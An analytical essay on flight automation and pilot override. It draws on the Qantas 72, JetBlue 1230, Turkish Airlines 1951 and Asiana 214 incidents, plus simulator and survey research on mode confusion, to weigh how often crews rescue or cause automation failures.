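NASA wants astronauts to be able to bypass the automation, but a pilot who takes over a fly-by-wire airliner by hand still controls it through computers. On 7 October 2008, the captain of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 travelling from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard, was flying by hand when the flight control computers pushed the nose down. He pulled back on his sidestick, the small control stick beside his seat, and for almost two seconds it had no effect.

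### How the false angle got through

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units. Each has an air data half, which measures airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and an inertial half, which works out the aircraft's attitude and position from its movements. About two minutes before the nose dropped, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, in everything it measured. According to the ATSB's final report, the unit marked most of its inertial data as invalid, so other systems ignored that data, but it marked most of its air data as valid, including the spikes. A person who saw that the inertial data was bad might have stopped trusting the whole unit. Airbus had designed the halves so that one could usually keep working when the other failed, which is sensible for most failures.

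The unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The most common false angle of attack was 50.6 degrees, which is almost exactly what a computer gets if it decodes the binary code for 37,000 feet, the cruising altitude, as an angle. A mislabelled number like this is well formed and within range, so neither a status flag nor a range check will catch it.

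Airbus chose to average the first two angle-of-attack values instead of taking the median because two of the three vanes can be wrong together. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can give similar wrong values, leading the computers to reject the correct value from the left. This happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design.

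Airbus changed the software in response, including the rule that held a remembered value for 1.2 seconds after a spike. Its engineers considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old angle, so the computers had to take a fresh one when the hold ended. For that single sample, they neither compared the three vanes for a sudden disagreement nor limited how fast the value could change. A separate rule rejected any source that disagreed for more than a second, but these spikes were too short to trigger it. The redesign dealt with two vanes being wrong together, but a second spike from one vane could still get through if it came as the hold ended.

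Each flight control computer also had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification, which contained the gap.

Once the unit had failed in this way, a pitch-down was not very unlikely. The flight data recorder sampled the angle once a second, and in the 12 minutes after the first spike about 4 per cent of its samples were 50.6 degrees. If the spikes came at random, each hold had roughly a 4 per cent chance of ending during another spike. The chance of getting through *n* holds safely would then be 0.96 to the power *n*, which falls to a half after 17 holds. This is only a rough estimate. The same unit had failed on the same aircraft in September 2006 and stayed on for half an hour without causing a pitch-down, but no recorded data survive from that flight, so the number of spikes it sent is unknown.

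### Two pitch-downs in three minutes

The table gives times in seconds from the start of the first pitch-down. Most come from the flight data recorder, but those for the hold and the return of the captain's control come from Airbus's simulations, which the ATSB used to reconstruct what the computers had done.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −121 | Unit 1 begins to send false data |
| −119 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain flies by hand |
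| −113 | The recorder captures the first false angle of attack |
| −75 | The crew engage the second autopilot |
| −59 | The crew disconnect it |
| about −1.2 | A spike starts a hold, and the computers use a remembered angle of 2.3 degrees |
| 0 | The hold ends during another spike, and the computers command the nose down |
| 1 | The elevators reach 10 degrees nose-down, and the captain pulls back |
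| about 1.8 | The captain's stick starts to have an effect |
| 2 | The nose is 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the load factor is −0.80 g |
| 4 | The load factor reaches +1.56 g |
| 16 | The second officer tells everyone to sit down and fasten their seat belts |
| 23 | The aircraft has lost 690 feet in all |
| 161 | The second pitch-down begins |
| 162 | The captain pulls back again |
| 165 | The load factor falls to +0.20 g |

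At time zero the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26, far above the 2 or 3 degrees normal in cruise. In response, the stall protection moved the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose) by 4 degrees. A second function added 6 degrees to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack.

Load factor is the force that people feel as weight, and in level flight it is 1 g. At −0.80 g, anyone without a seat belt accelerates towards the ceiling at almost the rate of a falling object, and covers a metre in about half a second. The load factor at the back of the cabin was probably beyond −1.2 g. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve of these people had serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment.

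The second pitch-down was milder. The nose went 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 400 feet in 15 seconds. Reproducing it in simulation took at least four spikes and two holds.

### What the captain's input achieved

The captain's pull on the stick had no effect for the first 1.8 seconds. The two functions stayed active as long as the angle the computers were using was above the value that triggered them, and the stick could not cancel them. The end of the spike stopped the nose-down command, and the angle the computers used then declined gradually to the true one. The aircraft lost about 150 feet in these roughly two seconds. In the second pitch-down, the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

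The aircraft lost the remaining 540 feet of the first descent after the captain had regained control, while he was raising the nose to return to its previous altitude. His commands still went through the computers, so nobody can neatly separate his part in the recovery from theirs, and the recorded data do not show what would have happened if he had left the stick alone. In normal operation, an A330 roughly holds its current path when the pilot releases the stick. Having withdrawn the bad command, the software would therefore probably have stopped the nose from dropping further but left the aircraft descending.

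Airbus also simulated a pitch-down just above 500 feet, at approach speed. The aircraft lost less than 100 feet if the pilots did not respond, and much less if they did. The function that had contributed 6 degrees of elevator in cruise does not operate at approach speeds. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would already have rejected the source of a spike that long. A pilot's response helps, but Airbus had also designed the system so that this fault could not push the aircraft into the ground on landing.

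A soft limit, which the captain could have overcome by pulling harder, might have reduced the injuries, because he was pulling about a second before the load factor reached its lowest point. But the elevators had reached their full nose-down deflection by then, so he would have been correcting a movement already under way, and no pilot could have reacted before the first people left their seats.

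The crew did reduce the danger from the second pitch-down without using the flight controls. The second officer switched on the seat-belt sign after the first pitch-down, and passengers had more than two minutes to buckle up. The second was also less forceful and would have caused fewer injuries anyway, so it is hard to say how many the warning prevented. When the first one struck, at least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and they were injured more often and more severely than those wearing them. With hindsight, the best use of the two minutes before the first pitch-down would have been to switch the sign on, because an unnecessary seat-belt warning does almost no harm, unlike a mistaken override of the flight controls.

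### Contradictory warnings and the diversion

The captain had realised before the first pitch-down that something was wrong with his data. The speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, and the computers were giving stall and overspeed warnings within seconds of each other, with no other sign that the aircraft was near either condition. The other pilot's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. This is a good example of using independent evidence to judge whether data are reasonable, and he did so early enough. He also sent for the first officer, who had just left for a rest break.

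However, none of the messages pointed to the flight controls or called for urgent action. The captain knew his display was wrong, but he had no reason to think the same bad data could move the elevators while he was flying by hand.

After the second pitch-down, fault messages scrolled up the screen faster than the crew could deal with them. The crew could not silence the chimes or the stall and overspeed warnings, which continued until landing. The automatic trim, which normally relieves the pilot of holding the elevators in position, had stopped working. The captain trimmed by hand and disconnected the automatic thrust in case bad data affected the engines too.

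The crew decided to land as soon as possible because people had been hurt and another pitch-down seemed likely. Learmonth, an airport on the coast of Western Australia with a long enough runway, was about 150 kilometres away. The pilots first reported an urgent problem to air traffic control, then declared an emergency after the cabin crew described the injuries. Speaking to them by satellite telephone, the airline's engineers in Sydney noticed that the fault messages all involved unit 1, but suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference. The crew also had to control the cabin pressure by hand and plan for manual braking. They tested the flight controls before descending below 10,000 feet, made a visual approach, and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

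This part of the flight makes a better case for having people aboard than the captain's pull on the stick. The crew chose which instruments to trust, took account of injuries that no flight computer could detect, and changed the destination. This part is weaker evidence that only people could have controlled the aircraft. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, and the second autopilot, which relied mainly on unit 2, was returning the aircraft to its assigned altitude when the captain disconnected it, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. Strictly speaking, disconnecting it was a false override, though probably a harmless one, since the bad command came from the flight control computers, not the autopilot.

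### A button on the overhead panel

Pressing a button on the overhead panel would probably have prevented both pitch-downs. The button turns off the air data half of unit 1, so the flight control computers would have used the other two units. The fault light beside it never came on, and the first instruction to press it appeared almost half an hour after the second pitch-down. The crew had followed an earlier instruction to switch the captain's display to another source of inertial data, but that did not stop the false angles.

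Airbus issued a new procedure after the accident, and another Qantas crew needed it on 27 December 2008, when a different unit of the same model failed in the same way on another A330. The crew turned off the air data part of the unit 28 seconds after the fault began, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Because the exposure was so short, this may have been partly luck.

The December crew could act that quickly because engineers had already worked out what had happened in October. This limits what their success can prove, since the fault had already been described. Airbus later wrote software to handle it, but crews could start using a procedure while programmers were still designing and testing that software.

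### What the software correction left open

According to the ATSB, with the remembered value gone, false data from any one of the three units no longer affects the software. But two units giving similar false angles at the same time could still outvote the correct one.

When Airbus designed the aircraft, its safety assessment listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated the effect as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. The analysts identified only one cause, a simultaneous failure of two units, and calculated its probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The actual pitch-down came after about 28 million flight hours, from a cause they had missed. One event is too few to give a reliable rate, and one in 28 million is still within what the regulations allow for a hazardous failure. But the calculation could include only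 causes that somebody had thought of, and the same will be true of the assessment for any revised software.

Airbus also checked how the A330's and A340's computers handled other data from these units. It found some weaknesses, but they mattered only if one of the three units was already out of action, and Airbus considered none of them significant. The manufacturer agreed to improve the unit's self-test, although nobody had established what triggered the fault.

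A crew still had work to do, such as comparing instruments, isolating a bad source and deciding where to land. But pilots had never been an effective check on a false nose-down command from the protection itself, and improving the software did more to protect passengers than better cockpit monitoring could have.

### JetBlue 1230

The correction applied only to the A330 and A340, because the A320's software had never used a remembered angle. On 30 October 2025, however, an A320 also pitched down without a command from its pilots. JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather. In a January 2026 text included in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, four flight attendants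 and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble.

The nose-down movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, based on preliminary American data. It probably happened while one of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) was taking over from the other. These computers move the elevators and the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the aircraft. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

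The autopilot stayed engaged, as the FAA noted in its later directive, and brought the aircraft back to its path. On Qantas 72, a pilot had to do this. JetBlue 1230 therefore shows that recovering from an uncommanded pitch-down does not always require a human. It is a limited counterexample, because the aircraft lost only about a seventh as much height as in the first Qantas pitch-down and the fault left the autopilot working. The autopilot also acted too late to prevent injuries to 22 people.

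Airbus sent an alert to operators on 28 November 2025, and European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. The American directive, which covered the A319, A320 and A321, required airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC and prohibited them from installing more. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* reported that about 545 American aircraft were affected and that each needed the fix before its next flight, because an uncommanded pitch-down might take an aircraft beyond its structural limits. Worldwide, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that, according to Airbus, fewer than 100 still needed work. On most of the affected aircraft, mechanics reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours.

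After Qantas 72, Airbus first gave crews a procedure and changed the software later. After JetBlue 1230, airlines had to fix the computers before flying again. Requiring the fix first seems right if the fear was structural damage, because a pilot who needs a second to react and more time to work out what is happening can't be relied on to prevent it.

### Solar radiation or cosmic rays

Airbus announced in November 2025 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A fast particle passing through a chip releases a small electric charge, which can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If a computer stores an angle of 2 degrees as 00000010 and a particle changes the third digit from the left, the number becomes 00100010, or 34. The chip is undamaged and the new number looks like any other, so the computer may use it unless it has a further check. One common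 check stores a few extra digits calculated from the number, which no longer match if a digit changes.

Scientists who study this radiation questioned whether the Sun was responsible. Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey told Space.com that solar radiation on 30 October had been unremarkable and far too weak to disrupt aircraft electronics. He thought a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system, was a more likely cause. Cosmic rays constantly strike the atmosphere, and the particles they produce are far more common at cruising altitude than on the ground.

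Dyer's objection seems sound, because a solar explanation needs a burst of solar particles and he found none. But it does not show that a cosmic ray was responsible. A changed digit usually disappears when the computer overwrites its memory or restarts, so investigators may find nothing wrong with the hardware. In January 2026, with its investigation still open, the NTSB listed only one possible contributing factor, a concern with the ELAC's software design, and did not mention radiation.

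The ATSB had faced the same difficulty with Qantas 72. It judged software bugs, damaged hardware, vibration and radio interference unlikely to have triggered the fault in unit 1, but found too little evidence to say whether a particle had struck the processor. Units of that model had run for more than 128 million hours in total, with three known failures, two of them in the same unit. Random particle strikes would be unlikely to cause two failures in one unit unless it was unusually sensitive, and the investigators suspected a slight weakness in its hardware.

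Airlines could reroute or delay flights to avoid radiation from a solar storm, but no forecast would help against a cosmic ray on an ordinary day. Flight control software therefore has to cope with a changed digit at any time, and faster than a pilot could.

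## Speed lost under automatic thrust: Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214

The Qantas captain had about a second to respond to a false command. Two other crews, each with three pilots in the cockpit, had more than 20 seconds to notice that their aircraft was flying too slowly on approach, but both reacted too late. At Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic thrust was using a false height reading. At San Francisco in 2013, the automatic thrust had stopped controlling the speed without any malfunction, and the pilot flying thought it still was.

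### Why minus 8 feet passed the checks

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 carrying 135 people from Istanbul, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when its radio altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet. Nine people died in the crash, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, left and right. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that each altimeter labels its readings as usable, unusable because of a fault, or unusable because the echo is too weak. The automatic thrust took its height from the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left had detected a fault in itself. The left altimeter had labelled its reading of minus 8 feet as usable, so the automatic thrust used it. This priority was left over from the original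 737, whose designers had put the captain's side first.

The reading of minus 8 feet was also within the altimeter's range of minus 20 to 2,500 feet. The altimeter reads zero when the main wheels touch the runway and between minus 2 and minus 6 feet once the nose wheel is down, so minus 8 was only 2 feet below the normal range on the ground.

The altimeter's manufacturer suggested that the radio signal had gone straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one. An echo from the ground 2,000 feet below takes about four millionths of a second to return, but a direct signal arrives almost at once, as an echo would if the aircraft had landed. Tests could not confirm this explanation, and the investigators never found the cause.

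From 2006, new 737s had automatic thrust software that compared the two altimeters and was meant to enter landing mode only if their readings were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had another manufacturer's equipment and could not use that software. In tests after the accident, even the newer software did not always prevent a false activation of landing mode.

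### How the descent hid the fault

The landing mode, which appears on the mode display as RETARD, moves the thrust levers to idle just before touchdown. It had four conditions:

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps, which are panels that extend from the wings for slow flight, are past 12.5 degrees.
3. The automatic thrust is in a mode that holds a speed.
4. The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

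The crew met the last condition when they began the final descent. An aircraft normally flies level until it meets the glide path, the 3-degree slope down to the runway, from below. At 2,000 feet, it meets the slope 6.2 nautical miles from the runway. Air traffic control turned Flight 1951 towards the runway too late for this, and it lined up at 5.5 miles, about 170 feet above the slope. To reach the slope, the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. RETARD then appeared on both pilots' displays and the levers moved to idle.

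The crew would have expected idle thrust at that point, since they needed to lose height and speed together. For about a minute, the false height reading produced roughly the right thrust.

The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working. It kept the aircraft on the glide path while the automatic thrust supplied almost no power, and it could do this only by raising the nose. The lift from a wing is

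*L* = ½ρ*V*²*SC*

where ρ is the density of the air, *V* is the speed, *S* is the wing's area and *C* is a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. When the speed falls from 144 to 107 knots (nautical miles per hour), *C* has to rise by a factor of (144/107)², or about 1.8, to keep the lift the same. By the end the nose was 11 or 12 degrees above the horizon on a path sloping 3 degrees down, which is an angle of attack of about 15 degrees.

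| Time | Height (feet) | Selected speed (knots) | Actual speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 160 | 168 | The crew start the descent, RETARD appears and the levers go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 160 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 160, then 144 | 158 | The crew extend the flaps fully and select the landing speed |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | 144 | The speed starts to fall below the selected value |
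| 10:25:47 | 460 | 144 | 107 | The stick shaker warns of a stall by vibrating the control columns |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 | – | – | A pilot pushes the levers fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | – | – | The recording ends as the aircraft hits a field |

The crew had 24 seconds between the moment the speed dropped below 144 knots and the stall warning.

### What the three pilots could see

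The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat. It was his 17th airline flight under supervision and his first to Amsterdam. The captain, in the left seat, was instructing him. A third pilot, the safety pilot, sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

The captain's display showed a height of minus 8 feet. It also lost its flight director bars, the lines that show a pilot how to steer, because they disappear when the measured height is below 50 feet. The first officer's display showed the correct height. Both displays showed the word RETARD for more than 80 seconds before the stall warning. For the last 24 seconds they also showed the speed dropping and the nose rising, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed changed colour and began to flash. The pilots could see little outside for most of the descent because of cloud.

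The crew had recognised that the altimeter reading was wrong. The captain said "radio altimeter" during a series of false landing gear warnings in the descent. About 70 seconds before the stall warning, the safety pilot remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But they didn't know which other systems used the reading. The pilots' documentation linked the right autopilot to the right altimeter, and no manual or course covered the automatic thrust's reliance on the left one. They could reasonably have thought that the fault did not matter. The Qantas captain had faced a similar gap in knowledge.

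The pilots did not need to know any of this to read the airspeed. During those 24 seconds the captain was going through the landing checklist with the first officer, and the safety pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. In poor visibility, the airline required crews to finish such preparations by 1,000 feet or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The captain had called out 1,000 feet and continued the approach.

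### Pushing the levers was not enough

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft would have flown on normally if the crew had applied full power and lowered the nose as soon as the stall warning began. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers a little more than halfway forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted him, and the automatic thrust pulled the levers back to idle.

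In the landing mode, a pilot can push the levers forward, but they move back when he lets go unless he has disconnected the automatic thrust. One pilot disconnected it three seconds after the warning, with the levers at idle. The crew pushed them fully forward six seconds later, and the engines took almost four seconds to reach full power. The controls allowed an override, but it took two actions, and the crew initially did only one.

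### Boeing's reliance on the crew

In 2004 Boeing reviewed two flights from 2003 on which the landing mode had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It ran simulator tests and decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have recognised that the design was unsafe and told pilots about it.

Boeing's confidence in pilots had some basis. Between 1999 and July 2009, its records list 12 reports of the landing mode coming on because of a false height reading. If the Amsterdam flight is one of them, and no other ended in a crash, crews dealt with 11 out of 12. The true share is probably higher, because crews reported few of these faults. For example, the mode had come on wrongly during two recent flights of the aircraft that crashed, and neither crew logged it.

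The break-even calculation usually lacks this kind of evidence, which suggests that *d*, the share of such failures that crews rescue, was above 90 per cent for this fault. But the fault occurred often enough to give pilots many chances to fail. Boeing estimated that in 2008 one altimeter or the other gave a false height without a failure warning 456 times, or about once in 17,500 flight hours. On the aircraft that crashed, investigators found 148 false heights in 1,143 flights. Most did no harm, which may be why pilots stopped reporting them. The missing reports made the fault look rarer to Boeing than it was.

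People still disagree about who was to blame. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* repeats a New York Times report that unpublished expert studies had found "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" at Boeing. In *Case Study*, James Albright complains of the opposite bias, accusing the Dutch investigators of treating the pilots as if they were bystanders to the crash, and adds sourly that perhaps they were. Both complaints have some merit, since Boeing knew about the fault and left pilots to deal with it, and these pilots did not look at their speed.

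### Asiana 214: how the automatic thrust stopped holding the speed

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people aboard, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that marks the glide path was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. The pilot flying was a captain with almost 10,000 hours' experience who was still training on the 777. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer was observing.

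Air traffic control asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 miles from the airport, and they did not descend steeply enough in the meantime. They were 450 feet too high about 5 miles out, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), an article based on the NTSB's final report. The pilot flying then tried to descend faster.

The 777 can hold a speed either by having the automatic thrust change the engine power, or by keeping the power fixed while the autopilot raises or lowers the nose. The mode called "flight level change speed", or FLCH SPD, uses the second method.

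| What the pilot flying did | What the automatic thrust did |
|---|---|
| Selected a fixed rate of descent | SPD mode: changed the power to hold the selected speed |
| Set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing | Stayed in SPD mode |
| Selected FLCH SPD to descend faster | THR mode: pushed the levers forward to climb, because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle to stop the climb | HOLD mode: left the levers where he had put them |
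| Set a target of 137 knots for landing | Stayed in HOLD mode, with no effect on the power |

After the fourth step neither system was holding the speed. The pilot told investigators he believed the automatic thrust was "always working" and would keep to the selected speed even after he moved the levers by hand. The descent from 6,300 feet may have encouraged this belief, because the automatic thrust was also in HOLD then, but the autopilot was still on and kept the speed steady by moving the nose.

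The change to HOLD appeared on the mode display, but none of the three pilots noticed it. The pilot flying had selected FLCH SPD without announcing it, although the airline's procedures required an announcement, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time.

The 777 also has a function that switches the automatic thrust back on if the speed gets too low. It would have acted at 124 knots with landing flaps set, but it does not work in HOLD mode. The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors on a visual approach and then turning on the monitoring pilot's again. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that the automatic thrust would have gone back to SPD mode and held 137 knots if both had been off at the same moment, but they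 never were.

### The last 500 feet

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly above the glide path, which would have satisfied a pilot who checked nothing else. But the speed was still falling, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 was right, and the engines were at idle. Asiana's rules called for a go-around, but few crews would have made one. According to industry figures cited by the NTSB, pilots continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to landing.

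The stall warning came about 28 seconds later, judging by the distance covered. At 219 feet the speed was about 130 knots, and all four guidance lights beside the runway had turned red, meaning the aircraft was well below the glide path. The instructor said, "It's low." The pilot flying seems to have taken this to refer only to height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.

A warning sounded at 120 knots. According to Lacagnina, the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots. The slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors* put the call at 110 knots and 90 feet. The stick shaker began at 103 knots and 39 feet. The engines were speeding up by then, but the aircraft could no longer climb away.

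NTSB investigators estimated that the two captains missed the low speed for about 17 seconds, in the instructor's case, and at least 24, in the case of the pilot flying, according to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015). The pilot flying could have felt the problem through the control column, which gets heavier as a 777 slows. But he had not trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. He had come from the A320, which does not need manual trimming.

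The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, the accidental loss of speed control, poor monitoring and the late go-around. The contributing factors it listed included fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described badly.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed, but argued that the automatic thrust should have maintained it after the pilot moved the levers. According to the broadcaster KQED, American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this problem. One of Asiana's ground instructors told investigators that he taught students about the exception, which he called an "anomaly", and that the pilot flying had been in one of his classes. Asiana had not changed its manuals or raised the matter with Boeing.

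### What each accident counts against

On Turkish 1951, the automation went wrong and the crew failed to save the aircraft. An aircraft with the same software and nobody aboard would presumably have crashed too, so the accident counts as a failed rescue and lowers *d* in the break-even calculation.

On Asiana 214 the automation had no fault for the pilots to catch. The pilot flying was right to stop the unwanted climb, but in doing so he unknowingly took over control of the speed. This accident counts towards *f*, the share of normal flights that crews wreck by taking over. However, it is weak evidence for removing the pilots. One of the investigators pointed out that the autopilot could have flown the descent along a path calculated by the aircraft's computer, but someone would still have had to land.

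The two accidents also suggest different fixes. The 737 needed a check that stopped a single false height reading from cutting the power. With that check, the crew might never have noticed a fault. The 777's sensor data were accurate, so no check on them would have helped. It needed speed protection that kept working in HOLD mode, or a much more noticeable sign that the automatic thrust had stopped controlling speed.

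In both cockpits the airspeed indicator was correct, and all three pilots could see it. Three pilots are a much weaker safeguard than they seem. If each of them missed a falling speed one time in ten, independently, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if they all trust the automatic thrust and are all busy with the landing, the chance is nearer one in ten. Shared causes of failure weaken voting among sensors in the same way.

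### Training, workload and displays

Defenders of human override can reply that these crews were poorly prepared for the task. The Turkish pilots had no manual that explained how the altimeter affected the thrust, and air traffic control had rushed their approach during a training flight. The Asiana pilots were tired, and their airline discouraged flying by hand. The NTSB thought that with more practice the pilot flying would most likely have trimmed properly, noticed the falling speed and added power.

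Most of this is true. Earlier 737 crews had the same fault and landed safely, which supports it and shows that pilots can do the job. But the Dutch Safety Board said that each of the difficulties on Flight 1951 occurs somewhere in the world every day, and that only the combination was unusual. An estimate of how often people rescue flights has to include busy crews and trainees, because airlines will always have both.

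Training also has limits. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, told a safety conference that people check automated values less as their manual work increases, citing decades of research. According to Rosenkrans, he said that practice and training could not easily remove this tendency. This is a serious problem for override on approach, when workload is highest and the crew has the least height in which to recover.

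Code7700's *The Human to Engine Interface*, a flying guide that covers both accidents, advises pilots to keep a hand on the thrust levers throughout the approach and to move them whenever they are not doing what the pilot wants. This easy habit might help, because the automatic thrust moves the levers on both aircraft. A pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were still at idle when the speed reached its target, but would then have had to think about what that meant.

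Both boards also asked for better alerts. The Dutch Safety Board wanted Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning. The NTSB noted that the 777's existing warning was designed for cruise, and wanted one for approach that accounted for the aircraft's height and the time the engines need to respond. Such warnings would probably save more flights than telling pilots to pay attention. But they weaken the argument that people are needed to notice what computers miss, because the computer would detect the low speed. The 737's display was already flashing at 126 knots, so its software had detected the low speed while the automatic thrust kept the engines at idle.

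Even with such an alert, the crew would have to respond correctly, which takes practice. At Amsterdam the first officer, who had recently trained for stall warnings on the 737, reached for the levers at once. The captain had gone many years without that training, which the rules had not required him to repeat.

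## Experiments and surveys on mode confusion and monitoring

The mode displays at Amsterdam and San Francisco correctly showed what the automatic thrust was doing, but none of the six pilots acted on them. Researchers have watched pilots in simulators and asked them about ordinary flights to find out how common such lapses are on flights that end safely.

Most of this work deals with two problems. *Mode confusion* means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. An *automation surprise* happens when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Confusion often leads to a surprise, but a pilot can be confused for an hour without one, and a sensor fault can surprise a pilot who knows which mode is active.

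### Why modes confuse pilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that mode errors changed as automation became more capable. Someone using an early word processor could press a key that meant something else in the current mode, but the machine then did nothing more until the next keypress. Cockpit automation keeps flying the aircraft after such an error. It also changes modes by itself when it reaches a target altitude or has to keep the aircraft within a limit, so pilots can become confused about the mode without touching anything.

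Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, give the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, which leaves the engines at idle, holds the speed by lowering the nose and ignores altitude limits in the programmed route. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude at which it was due to level off. The pilot at Bangalore apparently did this without realising how close he was. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash.

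Another A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its pilots used one window to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), the crew wanted an angle of about 3 degrees, but the autopilot applied their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, which is roughly four times as steep at approach speed. Both settings are permissible, so a range check would have accepted either.

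### Testing what pilots know

For the 1993 report, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of these pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help, since 54 per cent of pilots new to computerised cockpits reported not understanding some modes and features, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown another computerised type, though the second group had only 19 pilots. Fewer than one pilot in six replied, and those who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to do so.

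The stories are more informative than the ratings. One crew had entered a cruise altitude of 31,000 feet in the flight management computer, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000 and they did not change the entry. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft flew on level. By the time the crew worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

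Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a pilot selects a rate of climb that the aircraft can't sustain, the automation switches to a mode that protects the speed instead. This protection is sensible, but it can change the rate of climb sharply without the crew doing anything.

The researchers then designed an experiment around the weak points in the survey. Fourteen experienced 737-300 pilots and six who were finishing their training on the aircraft each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer recorded what the pilots did and how they answered questions during the flight.

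Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any routine task, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse with rare events. Before takeoff, the researchers asked them how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the automatic thrust pushes the levers towards takeoff power until the speed reaches 64 knots, so if a pilot merely pulls them back, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots forgot to mention disconnecting the automatic thrust. The Amsterdam crew had a similar problem when the automatic thrust returned their levers to idle. However, the experiment measured only what pilots said they would do, and two of the 16 said they would hold the levers back by hand, which would have worked.

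Later, with the aircraft locked onto the approach beams, the researchers asked the pilots how to cancel the approach mode if a controller suddenly wanted a turn. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. The researchers also cut off the glide path signal at about 3,000 feet. The glide path indicator and the steering bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to notice. Nobody timed these delays exactly, but they suggest that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

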